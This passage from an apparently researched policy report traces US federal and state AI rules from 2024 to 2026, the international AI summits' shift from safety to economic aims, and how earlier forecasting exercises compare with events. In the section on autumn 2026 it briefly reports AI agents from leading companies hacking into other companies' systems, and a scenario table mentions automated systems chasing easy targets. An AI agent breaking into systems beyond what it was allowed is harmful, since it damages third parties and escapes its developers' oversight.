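Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to train a model at the threshold. Officials could therefore learn about the hardware before anyone had used it to train a model that had to be reported.

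Companies had to report their tests, but the reporting section didn't require a model to pass them and didn't let officials delay its release. Much of the surrounding text consists of instructions to agencies, such as telling the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines on testing and the Department of Energy to build tools for checking whether AI could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

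### One entry in a list of 78

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 measures. Trump's reasons for the whole batch mostly concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and don't mention AI. A change of party in the White House was therefore enough to bring about the biggest reversal in American AI policy so far, without any argument about AI that day.

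Revoking Biden's order didn't automatically undo what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. Trump told two advisers to review agency actions taken under all 78 revoked measures. Three days later he signed a separate order on AI, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It set a new goal for American policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Advisers had to identify any actions under Biden's order that conflicted with this goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, but could keep the rest.

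The new order also called for an action plan within 180 days and revised memos on the government's own use of AI within 60 days. Trump replaced the policy without replacing the reporting duty, and the order put no other safety duties on companies.

### The government's own AI

The reversal was much smaller inside the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memos in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) rescinds the Biden-era memo on use but keeps much of its content. Each agency still needs a chief AI officer and an annual inventory of its AI systems.

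The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. People affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

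Brookings found more continuity than change in the two memos. Some of the changes loosened the rules and others tightened them. OMB's list of sensitive uses no longer includes election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. But agencies must now publish their waivers, and suppliers can't train commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

The new deadline matters more. Agencies originally had until 1 December 2024 to make their riskier systems comply, and the new memo gave them until April 2026. This postponement was a rollback even though the first deadline had already passed, because agencies that had missed it were no longer late.

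Neither memo binds private companies directly. Brookings notes that the government usually has to write such requirements into its procurement regulations before it can enforce them against contractors.

### A chip rule that is still on the books

Five days before Trump took office, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which set broad licence requirements for exporting advanced chips, with complicated exceptions. It also covered some model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

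More than a year later, Commerce still hadn't formally rescinded the rule. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the announcement wasn't a final action and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as a separate rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, which it hadn't done.

The Commerce Department sent a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department withdrew it on 13 March. In a mid-2026 update, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote that the old rule was still on the books but not enforced.

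This is a rollback by suspension rather than erosion, because Commerce announced that it would not apply the rule before anyone had enforced it.

Older controls on chip exports to China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries stayed in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. The administration later loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

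Policy then turned back toward restriction. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. House leaders from both parties also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### A renamed institute and an action plan

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute, which was part of NIST, had tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. The centre still does this, with an emphasis on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also gave it the job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

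This is agenda drift without a rollback, because the institute never had the power to inspect a model without the company's consent.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's focus as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls. The plan set out the administration's intentions and repealed nothing by itself. On the same day, Trump revoked a Biden order on AI infrastructure, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Biden had signed it about six months earlier, in his last week in office. The order mainly concerned building data centres and supplying them with power, so revoking it matters little for AI safety.

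### New duties in the states

Meanwhile, states were adding rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden's order used. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they can't punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

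New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its duties, which start on 1 January 2027, are similar to those in California's SB 53, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, so a company would no longer be the only judge of whether it follows its own safety plan.

States also regulated other uses of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

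### Washington against the states

Supporters of a single national standard first tried to stop this through Congress. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote defeated this attempt at rollback without adding a rule, and it made it easier for California to pass its law less than three months later.

Trump then tried an executive order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed that December, he describes Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has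 no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the later steps, and none was a statute either:

- On 20 March 2026, the White House proposed a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a policy statement. According to the draft, federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

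Federal pressure can still affect what states do. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is stagnation, because Utah had never adopted the rule.

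Colorado rolled back its AI Act twice, first by postponing it and then by narrowing it. The act, passed in 2024, targeted discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and its duties were due to start in February 2026. In 2025 the state postponed them to June 2026. In May 2026, before they could start, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

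Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued Colorado over the original law, and the state changed it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they can't fully explain it, since Colorado had already postponed the law months before Trump's order against state rules.

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft in June. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

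The industry's case for a national rule is mostly about cost and consistency. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Its president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate in December 2026, when he said that online safety laws conflict because some require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so.

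Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, answered that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to freezing state laws while the technology changes so fast, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

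### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to stop their tools from hacking in unintended ways. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes the accord's standards as voluntary.

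On the same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The change in wording does not affect the record of what the United States has reversed.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could matter more. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and it has 120 days to report on AI risks and how the government should respond. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter includes considering whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards.

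Such a duty would be narrower than Biden's, which covered training plans and test results before anything had gone wrong. But less than two years after Trump revoked that reporting duty, his task force is considering another. Its report will also cover the consequences of excessive regulation, so it may well advise against a new duty.

The FTC has also been investigating leading AI companies. An investigation can lead to penalties under existing consumer law, but it doesn't create a new rule on AI.

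None of these autumn measures had put a binding federal safety duty on AI developers by early December 2026. Commerce's interim rule on chips was binding, but it was meant to keep China from getting computing power.

### Scoring the record

The table scores three kinds of federal rule separately and gives each state its own row. A single score for the strictest federal rule would be 4 throughout, because chip export controls have been binding since 2022, and it would hide nearly everything described above. The California and New York scores cover only safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Colorado's scores cover its 2024 act and the replacement.

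| Rules | End of 2024 | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal: safety duties on AI developers | 3 or 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Federal: the government's own use of AI | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Federal: chip exports | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| California | Below 3 | Below 3 | 3 | 4 |
| New York | Below 3 | Below 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Colorado | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 |

The clearest fall is in the first row. Its starting score is uncertain because Biden's order told Commerce to require the reports, and a 4 would mean Commerce also enforced the requirement. Either way, the score drops to 2, because the safety institute and its voluntary agreements with companies survived. The White House accord is also voluntary, so it doesn't raise the score.

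The second row dips to 3 because OMB set a new deadline, and duties with a future start date score 3. The dip is debatable, since agencies kept their chief AI officers and inventories throughout, but it counts as a fall under the rule for doubtful cases. The 4s in this row assume that OMB makes agencies comply.

The scores in the chip row stay the same, although the United States suspended a rule, loosened controls on China and later tightened controls. Colorado's scores don't fall either, although the state postponed its law and then weakened it. California's score reaches 4 because its legal duties now apply and its attorney general can enforce them. The score isn't based on any record of penalties.

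The federal reversal in 2025 was partial. Trump removed the federal safety duty on AI developers and suspended the newest chip rule, but he kept most of the rules on the government's own AI. Binding duties on the leading developers now come from the states, which had begun legislating before the federal reversal. Colorado passed its law in 2024, while Biden's order was in force. California's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53 the same year, but the governor vetoed it.

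The state laws also leave gaps. A British official who had relied on Biden's reporting duty could now read the safety plans that companies publish under California law, but the US government no longer has a legal right to the detailed test results. Companies may still share some of those results voluntarily. Neither California nor New York requires the reports on computing clusters.

Congress may change the balance in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. If Trump vetoed the bill and every Democrat voted to override him, supporters would still need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

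Either version would raise the federal score for developers to at least 3. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers, so a state could not require stricter audits than Congress had chosen. Under Trahan's version, developers would have federal duties even in states such as Utah that have no law of this kind, and California could keep any stricter rules of its own.

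## How the AI summits changed from safety to economic opportunity

Over four international AI summits, governments shifted their focus from the dangers of the most advanced systems to who benefits from AI. This happened without a dated revocation like the one that changed American AI policy.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). "Frontier AI" here means mainly the most capable general-purpose models. Governments at the summit agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which opens with AI's opportunities but covers its risks at much greater length. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier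 models and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them. They also resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks, including through "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later summit in the series has had that name.

The second meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, without "safety" in its name. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Ten countries and the EU signed it, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's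 Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Safety was still a large part of the Seoul summit's work. The governments agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. Their declaration also had an annex on safety research, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

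Companies made two sets of promises at Seoul. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, leading developers made voluntary promises about managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) was about fostering an AI industry and "creating new added value", although it also affirmed safety as one of three values. The summits therefore already included economic aims eight months before the US presidency changed.

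| Place and date | Official name | Main text | Who signed | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | The declaration gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments; Seoul AI Business Pledge |
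| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and blocs, without the US or UK | A coalition for sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | The declaration recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" |
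| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | A joint declaration, if governments agree on one | – | – |

### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris statement's priorities included jobs, sustainable growth, the environment and international governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the summit also made official an observatory on AI's energy use and a coalition meant to unite leading companies on sustainable AI. France also wanted to attract investment in its own AI sector, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

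*France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories of the summit's statement, while HRD counts 64. China signed. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for what CSIS stresses were very different reasons.

The United States objected that "excessive regulation" could stifle AI, according to South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025). This report is brief and second-hand, but it fits what the new administration was doing at home.

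According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address other matters. The government also cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe. Going by their stated reasons, the British thought the text offered too little governance, while the Americans were worried about too much.

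Neither refusal is a rollback, because neither country had adopted the statement.

### What 92 signatories agreed to in New Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. It had 88 endorsements on 21 February 2026, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 endorsements, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are also on the list.

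The declaration's terms help explain this breadth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers. In diplomacy, taking note of something is about the weakest way to acknowledge it. The declaration also promises respect for "national sovereignty" and, in the passage on access, for national laws.

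The text is organised into seven themes, which India called *chakras*. The paragraphs on one of these, trustworthy AI, state that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Frontier models, loss of control and catastrophic harm do not come up.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as strong on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The earlier declarations in the series were not binding either.

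### Counting the words

The table shows how the wording changed, using counts from the main text of the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations. The counts exclude titles, headings, annexes and lists of signatories.

The safety group contains every word that begins with "safe" or "risk", including "safeguards" and "risk-based". The growth group contains every form of "growth", "innovation" and "opportunity", including "innovative" and "pro-innovation". A hyphenated word counts as one word.

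| Declaration | Total words | Safety and risk | Per 1,000 words | Growth, innovation and opportunity | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 33 | 29.1 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Seoul | 682 | 17 | 24.9 | 7 | 10.3 |
| New Delhi | 891 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |

The New Delhi Declaration contains no words for safety or risk. It would have about 26 if such words appeared at the same rate as in the Bletchley Declaration. "Frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley text, twice in the Seoul text and not at all in the New Delhi text.

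More surprisingly, words for growth, innovation and opportunity are barely more common in the New Delhi text than in the Bletchley text, so by this count the language of growth did not replace the language of safety that disappeared. This is partly because the word list omits words such as "adoption" that the New Delhi text uses to make its economic case. "Adoption" appears six times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley text.

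Several other choices affect the numbers:

- **Security.** New Delhi uses "secure" or "security" three times. Adding those words to the safety group would give it a rate of 3.4 per thousand, still far below Bletchley's.
- **Names.** Four of Seoul's 17 safety words are in the names of other things, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Without them, its rate is about 19.
- **Headings.** Two of New Delhi's headings contain "growth" or "innovation". Counting all its headings would raise its growth rate to 8.7.
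- **Paris.** The count leaves out the Paris statement, so it can't show whether safety words disappeared in one step or faded over two summits.

The number of times a declaration uses the word "safety" also doesn't measure what governments did, such as whether they tested models.

A revised draft dated 10 February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text and also contains neither "safety" nor "risk". The words were therefore not removed in the last few days of negotiation, though an earlier draft may have included them.

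### Abandoned or widened?

On one reading of this record, governments abandoned the summits' original purpose. They founded the series to deal with frontier risks and promised to keep doing so, but two years and three months later they signed a declaration that doesn't mention risk.

On the other reading, the summits broadened, and safety work moved to places better suited to it. Most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no company building frontier models. For them, the urgent questions may be whether they can afford computing power and whether AI will work in their languages. Such concerns predate the New Delhi summit, as the Bletchley Declaration already included helping developing countries. Specialists could meanwhile work on safety through the network of institutes agreed at Seoul and through the International AI Safety Report, an expert evidence review that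 grew out of the Bletchley summit.

A widening agenda explains why the summits took up new subjects, but it does not explain well why catastrophic risk disappeared. A wider agenda would normally keep the old subject and add others, as Seoul's did. The New Delhi text covered vocational training and energy efficiency but not catastrophic risk, although a sentence on it would have made the text only about 3% longer.

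Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. These 26 countries, which included the United States and China, had all accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. The larger group may have been able to agree only on a bland text, but its size can't be the whole explanation unless the newcomers objected to language that the original members still wanted. It is at least as plausible that the original members changed their minds, given what had happened in Washington.

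Governments did not abandon safety entirely, though. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, after the Seoul summit had broadened the agenda. In November 2026, governments held an AI safety summit in Barbados, outside the series.

At the end of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wants independent checks on advanced models and a way to report serious incidents across borders. The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, and there was no evidence that Washington or Beijing had agreed to anything.

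The separate safety summit in Bridgetown supports the idea that safety discussions have moved outside the original summit series. It also suggests that some governments no longer expected the original series to address safety adequately, since holding another summit seven months before Geneva would otherwise have been hard to justify.

### The test of the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a better test than the declarations of whether the summits abandoned safety or only added other subjects, because they contain specific promises by named companies. If the summits had only added subjects, governments would have kept following up on these promises or given that task to another body. Governments would have released the companies from their promises, or lost interest in them, if they had abandoned safety.

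In their Seoul declaration, the leaders only "note" the developers' commitments, which gives nobody the job of checking them. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't name the commitments, and a developer could break all of them without contradicting its text. It recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" in general, along with the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

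The network of safety institutes doesn't fill this gap on its own. The Seoul statement that accompanied it is about cooperation on safety science. Scientists can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but somebody else has to ask why its developer released it after promising to manage that risk. National or state laws can provide for this, as California's partly does, but only for developers within their jurisdiction.

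The view that the summits widened their agenda is right that research could continue elsewhere, but it doesn't identify anyone who took over responsibility for the companies' promises. The view that the summits abandoned safety is right about the loss of attention, but it doesn't point to a government decision to release the companies from those promises.

The summit declarations don't show whether the companies kept their commitments. If the companies quietly dropped them, the rules have eroded, but if not, the rules are the same as they were in May 2024, regardless of what diplomats have discussed since.

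### Plans for Geneva

Safety has a modest place in the official plans for the next summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: seizing AI's opportunities for prosperity and progress and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants a joint declaration that governments can develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. He wants as little regulation as possible and would leave most standards to companies, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). The budget is six million francs, small for this series of summits, and Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers rather than heads of government.

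Members of the Swiss parliament from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and to aim for verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

By 13 November 2026, the government had rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Six days later, it said it was ready to accept other motions that would have it seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the government gave no reasons and that the National Council, the lower house, votes next.

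### Agenda drift without a rollback

The AI summits continued and attracted more members, but their stated purpose changed from the safe development of frontier AI to sharing the benefits of AI in general.

Judging by the declarations, the summits' shift from safety to economic opportunity isn't a rollback, because the New Delhi summit neither repealed nor suspended anything agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. The commitment that comes closest to having been rolled back is the Bletchley promise to keep cooperating on frontier risks through future safety summits. That promise also named other channels, and the AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report can count as carrying it out. Within the summits, the promise has eroded, since it remains on paper but the latest declaration does nothing to fulfil it.

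International governance scores 1 on the 0–4 scale after Bletchley, which produced principles and an agenda, and 2 after Seoul, where companies made specific voluntary commitments. It stays at 2 after New Delhi, even though the New Delhi text would score only 1 by itself, because the Seoul commitments are still formally in place.

This kind of drift is easier to reverse than a repeal. Switzerland could put frontier risks back on the agenda without anyone having to readopt the Bletchley Declaration, and the United Arab Emirates could remove them just as easily a year later.

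## How the storylines compare with what happened

The sample contains eight exercises from before 2025. In the last column below, "depicted" means someone in the exercise withdrew an adopted rule or commitment. "Permitted" means the format allowed a withdrawal but the published account records none, and "absent" means the author wrote a story that contains no withdrawal.

| Exercise | Date | Kind | Path for rules? | Fall in governance, and its cause | Rollback |
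|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, early version | 2017–2019 | Role-play game | Yes, in play | None recorded | Permitted |
| *What failure looks like* | 2019 | Narrative in stages | Yes | Erosion, as companies capture regulators and automated systems chase easy targets | Absent |
| *Work/Technology 2050* | 2019 | Expert panels | Not scored | Not scored | Permitted |
| *Intelligence Rising*, later version | 2020–2024 | Role-play game | Yes, in play | Broken agreements and secret cheating, after a change of president or under pressure from rivals | Depicted, for agreements |
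| *What 2026 looks like* | 2021 | Dated narrative | Yes | None | Absent |
| Worldbuilding contest | 2022 | Dated timelines | Not scored | Not scored | Permitted |
| UK *AI 2030 Scenarios* | 2023–2024 | Five scenarios, mostly end states | In 4 of 10 storylines | Unnamed countries change unspecified rules, for no stated reason; safety checks lose their meaning as AI improves | Depicted, on doubtful wording |
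| *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | Dated narrative | Yes | None | Absent |

Two of the eight exercises depict a rollback (25%), three permit one without depicting it, and three leave it out (37.5% each). These shares depend heavily on what one counts. Only five of the published accounts let a reader judge whether governance fell, and two of those five (40%) depict a rollback. Excluding the vague sentence in the UK set would lower the 25% share to one in eight, while adding a ninth exercise with a rollback would raise it to 33%.

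The sample also includes only one government's scenarios and none from a Chinese or Indian institution, and several authors knew one another.

None of the five accounts describes a named government repealing a named rule on AI. Governance does weaken in some way in three of them, but mostly because rules stop working or partners cheat.

### Three tests

The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest three questions to ask of each exercise:

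- **Withdrawal:** does a leading state withdraw rules that it had adopted?
- **Cause:** does governance weaken because of a change of government or economic rivalry?
- **Forum:** does an international body or series of meetings change its purpose?

An exercise meets a test if the event appears anywhere in it, including among the wildcards. It fails the test if the author describes how the relevant rules develop but leaves out the event. It is "not testable" if the author doesn't describe how those rules develop, or if nobody recorded what the players did.

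"Not met" therefore describes a scenario's text and doesn't mean that a prediction failed. Any of the UK's five scenarios for 2030 could still come true, whatever the US government did in 2025.

| Exercise | Withdrawal | Cause | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, early version | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |
| *What failure looks like* | Not met | Not met | Not met |
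| *Intelligence Rising*, later version | Met, for agreements | Met | Not testable |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| UK *AI 2030 Scenarios* | Not testable | Met, in a wildcard | Not met |
| *Situational Awareness* | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The table omits *Work/Technology 2050* and the contest, which are not testable on any of the three questions.

The results are less damning than they look, because most of the writers were working when there was little regulation to repeal. When Christiano and Kokotajlo wrote, the United States had no specific duties on AI developers. To depict a repeal, either of them would have had to invent a rule, then have one government adopt it and another drop it. Of the three individual narratives, only Aschenbrenner's appeared while Biden's order was in force.

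The forum test is even harder for the early authors to pass, since the summits began only in November 2023. Aschenbrenner wrote a month after the Seoul summit, which had dropped "safety" from its name. But he thought a safety treaty was fanciful, so he had little reason to follow the summits.

### The change of president in *Intelligence Rising*

The later version of *Intelligence Rising* comes closest to the events of 2025, because in some games new Republican presidents broke with their Democratic predecessors' strategy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published this finding three months before Trump revoked Biden's order.

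The games match events well on the cause, but less well on what the new president abandoned. In the games, the president mostly abandoned agreements with other teams, while in January 2025 it was a domestic reporting requirement. Diplomacy on AI also suffered less than in the games, at least on paper. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

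The rules of the game may explain part of the difference. A team can take two policy actions per turn and a presidential term lasts two turns, so a new president has four actions in four years. Few players would use one to repeal a reporting duty. Trump revoked 78 measures in a single order on his first day, and adding one more to the list took almost no extra effort. A facilitator could make small repeals more likely by giving each new president a list of the predecessor's orders and letting the player cancel any number of them without using an action.

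The facilitators of the games also warned that governments might start out firm on AI safety, turn to other goals, and return to safety only after an accident. American policy has followed roughly that sequence. Biden issued his order, Trump revoked it, and Trump's task force came after the hacking by AI agents in 2026. However, the facilitators expected governments to become complacent, whereas the Trump administration changed course on purpose.

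Two matches don't prove that the game forecasts well. Some games also ended in cyberattacks or fighting between states after agreements collapsed, and anyone looking back in 2026 will naturally pick out the patterns that came true.

### The step missing from Aschenbrenner's story

*Situational Awareness* most clearly failed to anticipate the repeal, although its main prediction is still open. Aschenbrenner had a better chance than Christiano or Kokotajlo to include a repeal, because the order was in force and an election was five months away. He considered whether the choice of president would matter and concluded that it wouldn't.

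His defenders can reply that his claim was about a frightened government, and that the government wasn't frightened in January 2025. Events in autumn 2026 support his claim a little. After AI agents had caused real trouble, the president who had dropped the reporting duty set up a task force on AI risks.

But his story depends on officials finding out how dangerous AI has become, and the reporting duty was one way they could. Without it, the government has to rely on what companies choose to share and on incidents too big to hide, so it will probably become frightened later, or after a worse accident. In his timetable the leading labs merge by 2028, which leaves little time for that delay.

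Aschenbrenner also expected rivalry with China to make the United States guard its technology more closely. Instead, the United States loosened its controls on some advanced chips for about a year, then tightened them again in November 2026. Rivalry can evidently lead to either tighter or looser controls, depending on whether officials are more eager to deny a competitor chips or to sell them.

The omission in the UK set may matter more in practice because departments have used the set to test their policies. But it is less clearly a miss, since the set mostly describes 2030.

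### Steady deregulation would have been wrong too

A writer in February 2025 who tried to correct the one-way pattern by reversing it, with the United States repealing one AI rule after another until the end of 2026, would also have contradicted the record.

| Rules | Any rollback from January 2025? | Any tightening? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety duties on AI developers | Yes, revoked | No |
| The government's own use of AI | Yes, a later deadline | Yes, such as the duty to publish waivers |
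| Chip exports | Yes, one rule suspended and others loosened | Yes, the interim rule of November 2026 |
| California | None found | Yes, SB 53 |
| New York | None found | Yes, the RAISE Act |
| Colorado | Yes, postponed and then narrowed | Doubtful, since notices replaced stricter duties |

Steady deregulation fits the first row and perhaps Colorado. Steady tightening fits only California and New York.

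The 0–4 scores show a similar pattern. Each of the six sets of rules has three intervals between scored dates, which makes 18 intervals in which a score could change. Scores fell in two, rose in four or five, and stayed the same in the other 11 or 12. The choice of states inflates the number of rises, because these are states that passed laws. Adding Utah, which passed no such law, would add three more intervals without change.

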